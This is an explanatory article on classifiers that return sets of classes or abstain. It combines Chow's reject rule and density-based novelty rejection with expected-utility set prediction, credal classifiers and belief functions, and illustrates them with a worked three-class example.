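# Classifiers that return no class when an input is far from their training data: combining density estimation with utility-based set prediction

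## What the classifier returns, and the two reasons to be unsure

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples, called training data, to assign an input to one of a fixed list of classes. For example, it might classify a photograph of a mole as "melanoma" or "benign". Most classifiers return exactly one class for every input, even when the input belongs to no class on the list. In set-valued prediction, the classifier instead returns a set of classes, which may contain one class, several or none. When it returns the empty set, written ∅, it abstains.

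Always returning a class is a problem when an input is unlike anything in the training data. In 2021, *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness of image-based diagnostic artificial intelligence* tested a skin-lesion model on actinic keratosis and seborrheic keratosis, two conditions absent from its training data. The model classified them as melanoma or benign with about as much confidence as it had for real melanomas. A doctor could not have told from the output that the model had been trained on neither condition.

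### Near certainty where there is no data

Behind the returned class there is usually a class probability P(y|x), the estimated probability of class y given the input x. Bayes' theorem ties it to two densities. The class density p(x|y) measures how thickly the inputs of class y cover the neighbourhood of x, and the density p(x) measures the same for the training distribution as a whole:

P(y|x) = p(x|y) P(y) / p(x), where p(x) = Σₖ p(x|k) P(k)

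Here P(y) is the prior, the share of class y among all inputs, and the sum runs over the known classes only. If every class density at x were a billion times smaller, p(x) would shrink by the same factor, and dividing by it would leave every class probability unchanged. Class probabilities therefore compare the known classes with one another, but don't indicate whether any of them explains the input reasonably well.

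A small example makes this concrete. Let each input be a single number x, and let three classes A, B and C have equal priors and normal densities with means 0, 2 and 8 and standard deviation 1. Six inputs are enough to show most of what can happen:

| Input x | Distance from the means of A, B, C | Where it lies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 2, 8 | at the centre of A |
| 1 | 1, 1, 7 | halfway between A and B |
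| 5 | 5, 3, 3 | halfway between B and C, in the gap |
| 9.9 | 9.9, 7.9, 1.9 | on the outer slope of C |
| 10 | 10, 8, 2 | a hair further out |
| 20 | 20, 18, 12 | far from everything |

For the last input, x = 20, the logarithm of the odds of C against B is 6x − 30 = 90, so C is about 10³⁹ times as probable as B. A is even less probable than B. The class probability of C is about 8 × 10⁻⁴⁰ below 1, so a computer using double precision rounds it to 1. But the density p(20) is about 7 × 10⁻³³, compared with 0.13 at the centre of C, so known inputs almost never occur near 20.

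The error is in assuming that the input must have come from A, B or C. Given that assumption, the arithmetic is correct and C is overwhelmingly likely.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that ReLU networks, a very common kind of neural network, almost always become highly confident in one class as an input is scaled up. A ReLU network is built from units that output zero for negative values and pass positive ones through unchanged. It divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region its raw class scores, the logits, are linear functions of the input plus a constant. As an input is multiplied by a growing factor, it eventually stays in one region, where one class's logit almost always has the largest slope. The softmax function, which exponentiates the logits and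 divides by their sum, then drives that class's probability toward 1, as it did with 6x − 30 in the example. The proof requires only the weak condition that no two classes have identical slopes in a region.

Hein and colleagues also measured how far away an input has to be. They scaled images of random noise by α and found the smallest α at which a trained network reached 99.9% confidence. The median was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks. The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, and most of the scaled images were no longer valid images. But when the experimenters forced the pixel values back into the valid range, the networks still had more than 95% confidence on 98.7% of the images for MNIST and 99.9% for CIFAR-10.

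There has been progress since 2018. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds one extra class to the network and proves that, far enough from the data, this class dominates the original ones. But the proof applies only in the limit of great distance, and most unknown inputs that a classifier meets in use, such as members of a new class, are much closer. For those, the overconfidence persists. *Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026) trained networks on CIFAR-10 with the standard loss and tested them on photographs of house numbers. On some random seeds, the networks gave highly confident labels to digits that resemble none of the ten classes. Over five seeds, the networks were more certain about a known image than about a house number in about 88% of pairings, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points between seeds. The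 paper's proposed loss raised this to about 95%. *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (2026) also treats the problem as unsolved. The usual remedy is to include stand-ins for unknown inputs in training, but the paper argues that these stand-ins are picked by heuristic rules and may miss the regions where overconfidence is most likely.

Larger models show something similar. In *Rethinking Closed-Ended Medical VLM Evaluation*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked seven vision-language models, which take a picture and a text together, yes/no questions about medical images. With the right picture, accuracy averaged 76% and confidence 0.87. With a black picture, accuracy fell to 54%, barely better than chance, but confidence only fell to 0.79. With a randomly chosen scan from the same benchmark, confidence was 0.90, higher than with the right picture. Only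 the black picture is much like the input at x = 20. The wrong scan is still an ordinary scan, so a density check on the picture alone would have accepted it.

Some of the missing information is lost in the normalisation. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax output unchanged, so the probabilities don't reflect the overall level of the logits. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, 2026) compares two images from CIFAR-100, a hundred-class relative of CIFAR-10. The network classified the first correctly but ranked the true class of the second 27th. Its top probabilities were nearly the same, at 1.0 and 0.998, but a score computed from the raw logits was 32.5 for the first image and 14.1 for the second.

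Normalisation may not be the main culprit, however. *Noise reduction in BERT NER models for clinical entity extraction* (2026) cites work by Pearce and colleagues from 2021, who put more weight on overlap in the network's last layer, where an unknown input can end up with nearly the same internal features as a known one. If that is right, no recalculation from those features will separate the two, and a density estimate has to draw on something richer. (How to estimate density is a subject of its own.)

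### Two kinds of uncertainty

A classifier can be unsure for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty arises because the classes overlap at the input, so collecting more data does not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more data could reduce it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference with a coin flip and the Swahili word "kichwa". Someone who speaks no Swahili may give even odds to "head" and "tail" as the word's meaning, just as they would for the coin. A dictionary would resolve their uncertainty about the word, but the coin flip would remain uncertain.

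The odds are the same in both cases, which is a general weakness of using a single set of probabilities. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate this with a coin. If every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely, averaging over the possible biases gives heads a probability of 1/2. A coin known to be fair gives the same probability, although the first case is complete ignorance of the bias and the second is precise knowledge of it.

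The classifier needs a second number besides the class probabilities, because correcting the network's overconfidence would not be enough. Hein and colleagues prove that one older design, the radial basis function network, gives nearly equal probabilities to all classes far from its training data. This is better than near certainty, but a three-way tie at x = 20 would look exactly like a three-way tie at a point where three classes overlap, and a user might want to treat the two very differently.

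The density p(x) is the natural candidate for measuring epistemic uncertainty. Flexible methods such as neural networks assume little about the overall shape of the classes, so they learn about a region mainly from the examples in it, and in an empty region almost any labelling fits the data equally well. Hüllermeier and Waegeman therefore describe low density as a proxy for high epistemic uncertainty. It is only a proxy because p(x) does not measure the uncertainty that comes from choosing the wrong model, which is also epistemic, since a better choice would remove it. For example, a classifier that fits a straight boundary to classes divided by a curve will be wrong in places where training examples are plentiful.

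The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty only makes sense for a given set of features and a given class of models. For example, A and B overlap at x = 1, and no number of further readings of x will separate them. Measuring a second feature of each object might, but it would also spread the same examples over a larger space, replacing some aleatoric uncertainty with epistemic uncertainty.

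### Refusing the ambiguous and refusing the remote

The idea that a classifier may refuse is nearly as old as automatic classification. Chow (1957) designed a character-recognition system by attaching weights to errors, to rejections and to correct readings, and returned to the subject in 1970 with *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, which gives the best possible rule for trading one against the other. The reasoning fits in a few lines. Charge 1 for a wrong class, nothing for the right one, and δ for abstaining. Returning the most probable class then costs 1 − max P(y|x) on average, while abstaining costs δ whatever the input. Abstain, therefore, whenever

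max P(y|x) < 1 − δ

*Classification with Reject Option* (2025) states Chow's rule as a threshold on the highest class probability. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains that, with two classes and a penalty of 0.2 for returning no class, the classifier returns a class if its probability is above 0.8 and otherwise returns none.

Chow's rule is optimal if the class probabilities are correct and every input belongs to a known class. It doesn't help at x = 20, because the highest class probability there is so close to 1 that the rule returns C for any δ above about 10⁻³⁹. The rule detects ambiguity between classes, so this kind of refusal is called ambiguity rejection.

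Inputs far from every class need a separate test. Dubuisson and Masson (1993) proposed refusing to classify any input whose density p(x) falls below a threshold, which they called distance rejection. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) call the same idea "novelty rejection" in their survey, *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, and Schuster (2024) calls it "outlier abstention" in *Abstaining Machine Learning*.

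Hendrickx and colleagues also group models by the kinds of rejection they support. A model that estimates only P(y|x), such as logistic regression or a standard neural network, can reject for ambiguity because each prediction comes with a confidence, but it cannot reject for novelty because its output contains no information about p(x). A pure density method can reject for novelty but cannot detect overlap between classes. A model of the joint distribution of inputs and classes supports both kinds of rejection, since it gives both P(y|x) and p(x), but it is hard to estimate when the inputs have many features. The obvious alternative is to take class probabilities from one model and density from another.

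The two categories used by Hendrickx and colleagues do not exactly match the two kinds of uncertainty. When a model fits a straight boundary to classes separated by a curve, they classify the resulting uncertainty as ambiguity, whereas Hüllermeier and Waegeman classify it as epistemic.

### One class, several or none

Both tests can end in a refusal, and a classifier that only ever returns one class or ∅ gives the user no way to tell which test failed. Sets fix this. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe a reading of set-valued prediction in which each kind of output has its own meaning:

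- One class: both uncertainties are low enough. The training data cover the neighbourhood of the input, and one class stands out.
- Several classes: the data cover the neighbourhood well, but classes overlap there. Aleatoric uncertainty is too high to pick one of them.
- No class: the training data give too little support for any prediction. Epistemic uncertainty is too high.

If the classifier returns two diagnoses, a doctor can order the test that distinguishes them, but if it returns ∅, the doctor should re-examine the patient or check the camera. The classifier checks density first because, where density is very low, the class probabilities are based on little data, and it hardly matters whether they favour one class or split evenly. Some researchers disagree with returning an empty set for unfamiliar inputs. Akhavan Attar and colleagues, for example, return larger sets instead.

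Coverage is the probability that the returned set contains the true class, and an empty set counts as a miss. It is usually an average over all inputs, so it can be high overall but poor on some types of input. In work on selective classification, where the classifier returns one class or abstains, "coverage" instead means the share of inputs on which it makes a prediction. A better name for that share is the acceptance rate. If a classifier returns a non-empty set for 90 inputs out of 100, and 81 of those sets contain the true class, its acceptance rate is 90% and its coverage is 81%.

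Abstaining can therefore never raise coverage. If the input belongs to a known class, returning ∅ guarantees a miss, whereas a nonempty set might have contained the right class. If it belongs to a new class, every set of known classes misses, so returning ∅ doesn't improve coverage. Coverage also doesn't penalize large sets, so a classifier that always returned {A, B, C} would have perfect coverage on known inputs but be useless. Expected utility is needed to measure how much a set of two or three classes is worth.

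## Choosing a set of classes by expected utility

A useful set contains the true class and is short enough to act on. These aims conflict because each added class makes the set more likely to include the true one but leaves the user with more to rule out. One way to balance them is to keep either the average set size or the chance of missing the true class below a chosen level and minimise the other. *Randomized multi-class classification under system constraints* (2025) describes both versions. Both limits apply to averages over all inputs, and neither version assigns a value to any particular set.

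The user decides how much a set of each size is worth when it contains the true class. For each input, the classifier returns the set with the highest expected utility, which is its average worth under the class probabilities.

### What a set is worth

Mortier, Wydmuch and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Set-Valued Prediction in Multi-Class Classification*, bring most earlier proposals into one family of utilities. If the true class is y and the classifier returns the set S, the utility is

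u(y, S) = g(|S|) if S contains y, and 0 otherwise

Here |S| is the number of classes in S, and g is a list of values between 0 and 1, one for each set size from 1 up to K, the number of known classes. The classifier doesn't know y, so it averages over the class probabilities. Classes outside S contribute nothing to the average, and every class inside S contributes with the same factor g(|S|). That leaves

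expected utility of S = Σ u(y, S) P(y|x) = g(|S|) × P(S|x)

where P(S|x) is the sum of the class probabilities in S.

A set containing only the correct class should get full marks, so g(1) = 1. Larger sets should be worth less, so g should decrease with set size. Recall is the measure with g(s) = 1 for every size, so, like coverage, it doesn't penalise large sets.

Finally, g(s) should be at least 1/s. Suppose A and B each have probability 0.5 and g(2) is 0.4. Returning the pair then has an expected utility of 0.4, but returning A alone has 0.5, so the classifier would never return the pair. The same holds for sets of any size. If g(s) is below 1/s, then g(s) × P(S|x) < P(S|x)/s ≤ max P(y|x), because the average probability of the classes in a set can't exceed the probability of the top class. Returning the top class alone therefore has a higher expected utility than returning the set.

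The utilities in common use differ mainly in how fast g falls:

| Utility | g(s) | g(2) | g(3) | g(10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1/s | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.100 |
| 1.6, 0.6 utility | 1.6/s − 0.6/s² | 0.650 | 0.467 | 0.154 |
| F1 | 2/(s + 1) | 0.667 | 0.500 | 0.182 |
| 2.2, 1.2 utility | 2.2/s − 1.2/s² | 0.800 | 0.600 | 0.208 |
| F5 | 26/(s + 25) | 0.963 | 0.929 | 0.743 |

F1 and F5 belong to the Fβ family from information retrieval, g(s) = (1 + β²)/(s + β²).

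Each row corresponds to an attitude to risk. When A and B are tied, guessing one of them gives a utility of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, while returning the pair gives g(2) for certain. Under precision, the two options have equal expected utility, which suits someone indifferent to risk. Mortier and colleagues consider precision pointless for set prediction for this reason. In their example, ten classes out of a hundred have probability 0.1 each. The obvious answer is the set of ten, but under precision its expected utility is 0.1, the same as that of any one of the ten alone. Under the 1.6, 0.6 utility, the set has a higher expected utility, 0.154, than any single class.

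A user can also read g(2) as a threshold. When only two classes are plausible, the classifier returns the likelier one alone if its probability exceeds g(2). A doctor who chooses the 1.6, 0.6 utility is therefore asking for a single diagnosis only when its probability exceeds 65%. The 2.2, 1.2 utility raises this threshold to 80%, and F5 to 96%.

The utility formulas also limit how cautious the classifier can be when many classes are equally probable. A set of s such classes has s × g(s) times the expected utility of a single one of them. This ratio never exceeds 1.6 for the 1.6, 0.6 utility, but it can approach 26 for F5, which is why F5 produces large sets. Mortier and colleagues give the example of a badly written 2 that their model classified as most likely a 9. Using F1 gave {9, 3}, which omits the correct class, while F2 gave {9, 3, 2} and F5 gave six of the ten digits.

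Under the reject-option utility, the classifier returns either one class, worth 1 if correct and 0 if wrong, or the full list of K classes, worth 1 − a. The full list always contains the true class, so its expected utility is 1 − a, and the classifier returns it whenever max P(y|x) < 1 − a. This is Chow's rule, with a as the penalty for abstaining. It suits a user who can hand a case to an expert but has no use for a shortlist. The penalty must be below 1 − 1/K, or guessing the most probable class would always be at least as good as abstaining.

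Mortier and colleagues define g for sizes between 1 and K as g(s) = 1 − a((s − 1)/(K − 1))ᵇ. With b above 1, the first few extra classes lower g(s) only slightly and later ones lower it more, which fits a user who can tolerate large sets. But some choices of a and b make g(s) less than 1/s, so a user of this formula has to check that g(s) is at least 1/s at every size.

### Checking K sets instead of all of them

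K classes form 2ᴷ − 1 non-empty sets. With 256 classes that is about 10⁷⁷, far too many to compare. But the expected utility of a set is g(|S|) × P(S|x), and g is the same for all sets of size s. The best set of that size is therefore the one with the largest total probability, which contains the s most probable classes. So the classifier sorts the classes by probability and compares only K candidates: the top class, the top two, and so on up to the full list.

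Often it can stop earlier. Mortier and colleagues prove that once the expected utility drops from one candidate to the next, it keeps dropping, provided g satisfies what they call (1/x)-convexity:

1/g(s + 1) ≤ ½ (1/g(s) + 1/g(s + 2)) for every s from 1 to K − 2

The condition is easier to understand if the expected utility of a set of size s is written as a fraction, with the set's total probability divided by 1/g(s). Adding the next class adds its probability to the numerator and 1/g(s + 1) − 1/g(s) to the denominator. The fraction rises only if the ratio of these two increases is greater than the fraction's current value. Classes are added in order of decreasing probability, and (1/x)-convexity means that the increase in the denominator never gets smaller, so this ratio never rises from one class to the next. Therefore, once a class has lowered the expected utility, all later ones lower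 it too.

Precision, the Fβ family and the two utilities with coefficients (1.6, 0.6) and (2.2, 1.2) satisfy the condition, but a utility that equals 1 for a correct single class and 0.5 for any larger set containing the true class does not. If the class probabilities are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the sets of the one, two and three most probable classes have expected utilities of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.5. A classifier that stopped at the first drop in expected utility would return one class, although the set of all three is best.

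A utility can be (1/x)-convex even if g(s) is below 1/s at some size, contrary to another claim by Mortier and colleagues. One example is g(s) = 1/s². Its reciprocal, s², rises by 3, then 5, then 7, so stopping early is safe. But the classifier will never return more than one class with this utility, so (1/x)-convexity and g(s) ≥ 1/s need to be checked separately.

With thousands of classes, computing all the class probabilities is the slow part. Mortier and colleagues tried two shortcuts that look for only the most probable classes. One treats the task as a nearest-neighbour search. On DMOZ, a collection of texts in 11,939 classes, it cut the time per text from 55 milliseconds to under 3, while the average F1 utility fell from 40.9 to 40.1 on a scale of 100. The other arranges the classes in a tree and searches only the promising branches. It was even faster on most datasets but usually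 reduced utility more.

### The running example

The following table lists the best set of each size for each of the six inputs under the 1.6, 0.6 utility. The last column gives the density for later comparison.

| Input x | Best single class | Best pair | All three | Returned set | Density p(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.881 | 0.650 | 0.467 | {A} | 0.151 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.650 | 0.467 | {A, B} | 0.161 |
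| 5 | 0.500 | 0.650 | 0.467 | {B, C} | 0.003 |
| 9.9 | 1.000 | 0.650 | 0.467 | {C} | 0.022 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.650 | 0.467 | {C} | 0.018 |
| 20 | 1.000 | 0.650 | 0.467 | {C} | 7 × 10⁻³³ |

At x = 0, A has a probability of about 0.88 and B has nearly all the rest. The pair {A, B} would almost certainly contain the true class, but a correct pair has a utility of only 0.65, so the classifier returns {A}. At x = 1, each class alone has an expected utility of 0.5 and the pair has 0.65, so the classifier returns the pair. It switches from {A} to {A, B} at about x = 0.69, where P(A|x) falls to 0.65, and from {A, B} to {B} at about x = 1.31. Under the 2.2, 1.2 utility, it would return the pair over a wider range, from about x = 0.31 to 1.69. Under F5, it would return the pair even at x = 0.

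### Results on real data

Mortier and colleagues tested the exact method on ten image, text and biological datasets with between 10 and 12,166 classes. On each one they trained a model for the class probabilities and gave the same probabilities to several rules for choosing a set. One rule always returns the top one, three or five classes. Another adds classes until their total probability passes a threshold. A third is conformal prediction, which sets its cut-off so that the set contains the true class at a chosen rate. Caltech-256, with 14,890 test images in 256 object categories, gives a fairly typical picture. The scores are average utilities multiplied by 100:

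| Rule | 1.6, 0.6 utility | 2.2, 1.2 utility | F5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest expected utility | 81.9 | 83.4 | 89.1 |
| Top class only | 81.5 | 81.5 | 81.5 |
| Top three classes | 42.5 | 54.7 | 84.6 |
| Total-probability threshold | 69.7 | 72.3 | 85.6 |
| Conformal, 10% misses allowed | 77.1 | 81.0 | 87.8 |
| Conformal, 1% misses allowed | 45.4 | 49.5 | 75.2 |

Maximising expected utility scores highest in every column, but under the 1.6, 0.6 utility it beats returning the top class alone by less than half a point. A user who is only that mildly risk-averse gains little on average from sets, although the gain on the ambiguous images may still matter. Under F5 the gain is nearly eight points. The threshold rule's score of 69.7 probably understates how well the rule can do. With a low enough threshold, it returns the top class alone and would have scored 81.5, so the score is likely low because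 the experimenters tried only ten threshold values.

The method depends heavily on the class probabilities. On DMOZ, maximising expected F5 utility scored 39.8, whereas always returning the top five classes scored 53.5. With correct probabilities, the best set for each text would have an expected utility at least as high as that of its top five classes, so the shortfall must come mostly from poor probability estimates. Mortier and colleagues prove that the utility lost at an input grows no faster than the total error in its class probabilities. The less demanding 2.2, 1.2 utility still helped on DMOZ, where its sets averaged 2.7 classes and contained the true one 52% of the time, up from 40% for the top class alone.

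Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Compact set-valued deep ensembling in multi-class classification*, try to improve the probabilities and extend the utility. An ensemble averages the predictions of many networks, which take a lot of computation to train and memory to store. Tran and colleagues get a similar effect from a single Bayesian neural network. It processes each test image 100 times, with weights that vary at random each time, and the classifier uses the combined probabilities to choose a set of classes.

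Tran and colleagues use the utility g(s) = (α + (1 − α)/s)/s for a correct set of s classes, where α controls how cautious the classifier is. Setting α to 1 gives precision, 1.6 gives the 1.6, 0.6 utility, and 2.2 gives the 2.2, 1.2 utility. Since g(2) equals (α + 1)/4, α must stay below 3, the value at which a correct set of two classes would score as much as a correct single class. Tran and colleagues prove that within this range, increasing α never removes a class from the returned set.

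The extension gives partial credit for near misses. Suppose a drone inspects crops and the classifier's prediction determines which expert visits the farm. Predicting the wrong disease of the right plant still sends the right expert. Tran and colleagues give a credit of 1 to the correct class, 0.25 to any other class in the same group and 0 to the rest, then add up the credits in the set and multiply by g. The classifier ranks classes by expected credit instead of probability, and the K-set search works as before.

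In one example, a classifier assigned a photograph of a cat probabilities of 0.39 for horse, 0.16 for ship and 0.15 for cat. With the ordinary utility, it returned {horse, ship}. When the utility gave partial credit for other animals, the score for cat rose to 0.29, and the classifier returned {horse, cat}.

Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, on pictures of clothing and on 61,486 plant-leaf images in 39 classes, with and without heavy random noise. When a network trained on clean images was tested on noisy ones, the accuracy of its single-class predictions fell by almost 60% on CIFAR-10 and the leaf images. Returning sets of classes recovered part of the loss, and the sets with more than one class contained only about two on average. But they consider the benefit limited when the change in the images produces many inputs unlike the training data, and suggest methods based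 on sets of probability distributions for such cases.

For one clean photograph of a cat, the network spread its probability widely and the classifier returned {bird, cat, frog}. The experimenters then added noise, which made the picture less like the training data. Yet the same network now gave frog a probability of 0.86, and the classifier returned {frog}, a smaller set that left out the correct class.

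### Why low density leaves the choice unchanged

Better probabilities would help where training data are plentiful, but maximizing a utility of this kind can't be used to detect that an input has no training data nearby. The expected utility of a set S is Σ u(y, S) P(y|x), which depends on the input x only through the class probabilities. If every class density at x shrinks by the same factor, those probabilities don't change, so the best set stays the same even when the density is almost zero. This holds for any utility that depends only on the true class and the returned set, including those with partial credit.

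The running example shows this if each object also has a second measurement z with the same standard normal distribution in all three classes. Because z doesn't help tell the classes apart, P(A) at x = 0 is 0.88 for every z. At z = 10 the density is about 2 × 10⁻²² times its value at z = 0, yet the classifier still returns {A} with expected utility 0.88. Even without z, the inputs x = 1 and x = 5 both give a pair of classes with expected utility 0.65, although the density at x = 5 is about 55 times lower.

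Mortier and colleagues save time in their nearest-neighbour search by skipping the denominator of the softmax, since dividing every score by the same number cannot change which set is best.

*Generalized Prediction Set with Bandit Feedback* (2026) assigns the empty set, ∅, to atypical inputs, but maximizing expected utility under the utility family never selects it. Because ∅ contains no class, its utility is 0 whatever the true class is. The most probable class has a probability of at least 1/K, so the set containing only that class always has a higher expected utility. Mortier and colleagues leave ∅ out of the candidates. They state that their framework covers only aleatoric uncertainty and name density estimation combined with an empty set as a possible next step.

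If the user gives ∅ a fixed utility c, the classifier abstains whenever U*(x), the highest expected utility of any non-empty set, falls below c. U*(x) depends only on the class probabilities, so this is another rule based on P(y|x), related to Chow's. The set of all K classes always has expected utility g(K), so U*(x) is never lower than g(K), and the classifier never abstains if c is below g(K). In the example, g(3) is 0.467, but no x makes all three classes equally likely, so c must exceed about 0.65 before the classifier abstains anywhere.

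With c = 0.7, the classifier abstains at x = 1 and x = 5, where two classes tie. Of the six inputs, x = 1 has the highest density, so the classifier abstains where it has the most data. At x = 20 it still returns {C}. With c = 0.9, it also abstains at x = 0, near the centre of A. To make it abstain at x = 20, c would have to be so close to 1 that it would abstain on the other five inputs as well. A utility that rewards returning ∅ on unknown inputs could do better, but computing its expected value requires the probability that the input is unknown, which the class probabilities don't include.

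## Whether lack of data should give no class or every class

How likely an input is to be unknown depends partly on whether classes missing from the list can occur. Researchers make different assumptions about this, so their classifiers behave in opposite ways when there are few training data near an input. A density-based classifier returns ∅, which makes sense if the input may belong to a missing class. A credal classifier represents ignorance by a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. It returns more classes as ignorance increases, and all K of them under complete ignorance, which makes sense if the true class must be on the list.

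### Closed and open worlds

Hüllermeier and Waegeman explain that in a closed world, the list of possible answers is complete. One of the listed answers must then be true, so the empty set is logically impossible. In an open world, the list may be incomplete, and the empty set can mean that the truth lies outside it. For example, "heads" and "tails" cover every coin toss until someone introduces a rule that counts a badly executed toss as "invalid".

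Suppose an input belongs to one of K classes, and any distribution over those classes might be correct. A cautious user can judge each set of classes by its lowest expected utility across these distributions. If a set omits a class, its lowest expected utility is 0, because all the probability might be on that class. The full set always contains the correct class, so its expected utility is g(K), the utility of a correct set of K classes, under every distribution. Picking one class at random would guarantee an expected utility of 1/K, which is no better because g(K) is at least 1/K. In a closed world, then, a classifier with no information about which class is correct should return all K classes.

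The guaranteed utility shrinks quickly as the list gets longer. Under the 1.6, 0.6 utility, it is 0.467 for three classes and about 0.0016 for a thousand.

Now suppose new classes can occur. The worst case for any non-empty set is an input from a new class, where even the full set has utility 0. Returning ∅ can do better if the user gives it utility 1 − δ on inputs from known classes and 1 on inputs from new ones, because its utility is then always at least 1 − δ. So in an open world, a classifier with no information about an input should return ∅, as long as the penalty δ for abstaining is below 1.

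### How a credal classifier adds classes

A credal set is a closed, convex set of probability distributions, where convex means that any weighted average of two members is also a member. The imprecise Dirichlet model is a simple way to build one. It adds s imaginary examples to the data, typically one or two, without specifying their classes. If n of the N examples near an input belong to a class, the probability of that class ranges from n/(N + s), if none of the imaginary examples belong to it, to (n + s)/(N + s), if all of them do.

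The classifier then returns every class that no other class dominates. One class dominates another if it is more probable under every distribution in the credal set. The table shows the result for three neighbourhoods with s = 2. Its last column gives the set S with the highest worst-case value under the 1.6, 0.6 utility, which is g(|S|) times the lowest probability that the credal set allows for S.

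| Nearby examples of A, B, C | P(A) | P(B) | P(C) | Undominated classes | Best worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300, 200, 0 | 0.598–0.602 | 0.398–0.402 | 0–0.004 | {A} | {A, B} |
| 3, 2, 0 | 0.43–0.71 | 0.29–0.57 | 0–0.29 | {A, B} | {A, B, C} |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0–1 | 0–1 | 0–1 | {A, B, C} | {A, B, C} |

The proportions in the first two rows are the same, but five examples are too few to establish that A is more probable than B. Both rules return larger sets with less data. They differ in the first row, where dominance returns A alone even though 40% of the neighbours belong to B. Dominance ignores overlap between classes once there are enough data to rank them, so a pair of undominated classes indicates too little data. A user who sees {A, B} needs to know which rule produced it, because a pair chosen by expected utility usually indicates overlap instead.

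Zaffalon's naive credal classifier (2002) puts intervals like these on the share of each class and on the frequency of each attribute value within a class. It then multiplies them, assuming the attributes are independent within each class. An attribute value that rarely occurred in training has a wide interval, which tends to enlarge the returned set.

The builder still has to choose s, which determines how quickly the intervals narrow. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe an objection by Lassiter (2020) to starting from complete ignorance, with every possible prior in the credal set. Some of those priors are so extreme that no finite sample can outweigh them, so the set never shrinks and the classifier never learns. The builder therefore has to exclude some priors in advance, and the choice of which ones to exclude is partly arbitrary.

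In *Reliable Multi-class Classification based on Pairwise Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, Nguyen, Destercke and colleagues (2018) record why each class is in the set. For every pair of classes, they weight every possible logistic regression model by how well it fits the training data relative to the best one. A class is plausible to the degree that some well-fitting model strongly favours it over the other. If both classes are plausible, the uncertainty is epistemic, because the data are compatible with opposite answers. If neither is plausible, the well-fitting models all put the probability near one half, and the uncertainty is aleatoric.

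In their example with five classes, the pair of classes 1 and 2 scores 0.6 for epistemic uncertainty, 0.3 for aleatoric uncertainty and 0.1 for a preference for class 2. The method looks for the most probable consistent ranking of all five classes, in which two classes may be tied or impossible to compare. In that ranking, classes 1 and 2 can't be compared, and each of the other three ranks below some other class. The classifier therefore returns {1, 2}, and the pairwise scores show that it returned both mainly for lack of data. But the method still assumes a closed world, so if it couldn't compare any pair of classes, it would return all five.

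Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, make the credal set depend directly on the training data near the input. They compare the network's internal features for the input with those of each training example and give the example a weight between 0 and 1 according to its closeness. The sum of the weights, e(x), is the total evidence, and the share of it that comes from class y is the local estimate p̂(y). The credal set starts from every distribution p that satisfies

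KL(p̂ ‖ p) ≤ ln(1/α) / e(x)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far p is from p̂, and α sets how implausible a distribution must be before the method excludes it. A class with no examples nearby can then have a probability of up to 1 − α^(1/e(x)). For α = 0.05, this limit is 0.03 if the evidence amounts to 100 examples, 0.45 if it amounts to five, and 0.95 if it amounts to one.

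Up to a constant factor, e(x) is a kernel density estimate, the kind of score that a density gate compares with its threshold. So with the same estimate at the same input, a density-based classifier can return ∅ while a credal one returns the full set. A more accurate estimate can't remove this difference, because it comes from the assumption about new classes.

Löhr and colleagues turn the credal set into a single distribution that limits the worst losses, rather than returning a set of classes. They report that this avoids catastrophic decisions while lowering average performance only slightly. When there is no evidence and the loss is the usual logarithmic loss, the distribution gives every class equal probability. Maximising one of the usual risk-averse utilities then gives the full set, as the worst-case argument does. But a user who sees only the final distribution can't tell a lack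 of evidence from a genuine tie between classes.

### Belief that no class receives

Belief functions, also known as Dempster-Shafer theory, represent ignorance by leaving some belief unassigned to any single class. Ma and Denœux (2019), in *Making Set-Valued Predictions in Evidential Classification*, use a neural network that gives each class a share of belief, called its mass, and gives the rest to the full set of classes. This remaining mass supports the claim that one of the classes is right without favouring any of them.

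Suppose A has a mass of 0.3, B has 0.1, C has none, and the remaining 0.6 is on the full list. The following table applies four of the rules that Ma and Denœux compare, under the 1.6, 0.6 utility:

| Rule | Treatment of the unassigned 0.6 | Returned set |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Goes to whichever class is worst for the set | {A, B, C}, worth 0.467 |
| Pignistic | Split equally among the classes | {A, B}, worth 0.52 |
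| Maximax | Goes to whichever class is best for the set | {A}, worth 0.9 |
| Interval dominance | P(A) is 0.3–0.9, P(B) 0.1–0.7, P(C) 0–0.6 | {A, B, C}, since the intervals overlap |

The same evidence can lead to a prediction of one, two or three classes, depending on how pessimistic the user is. The prediction is never ∅, because Ma and Denœux leave the empty set out of the options.

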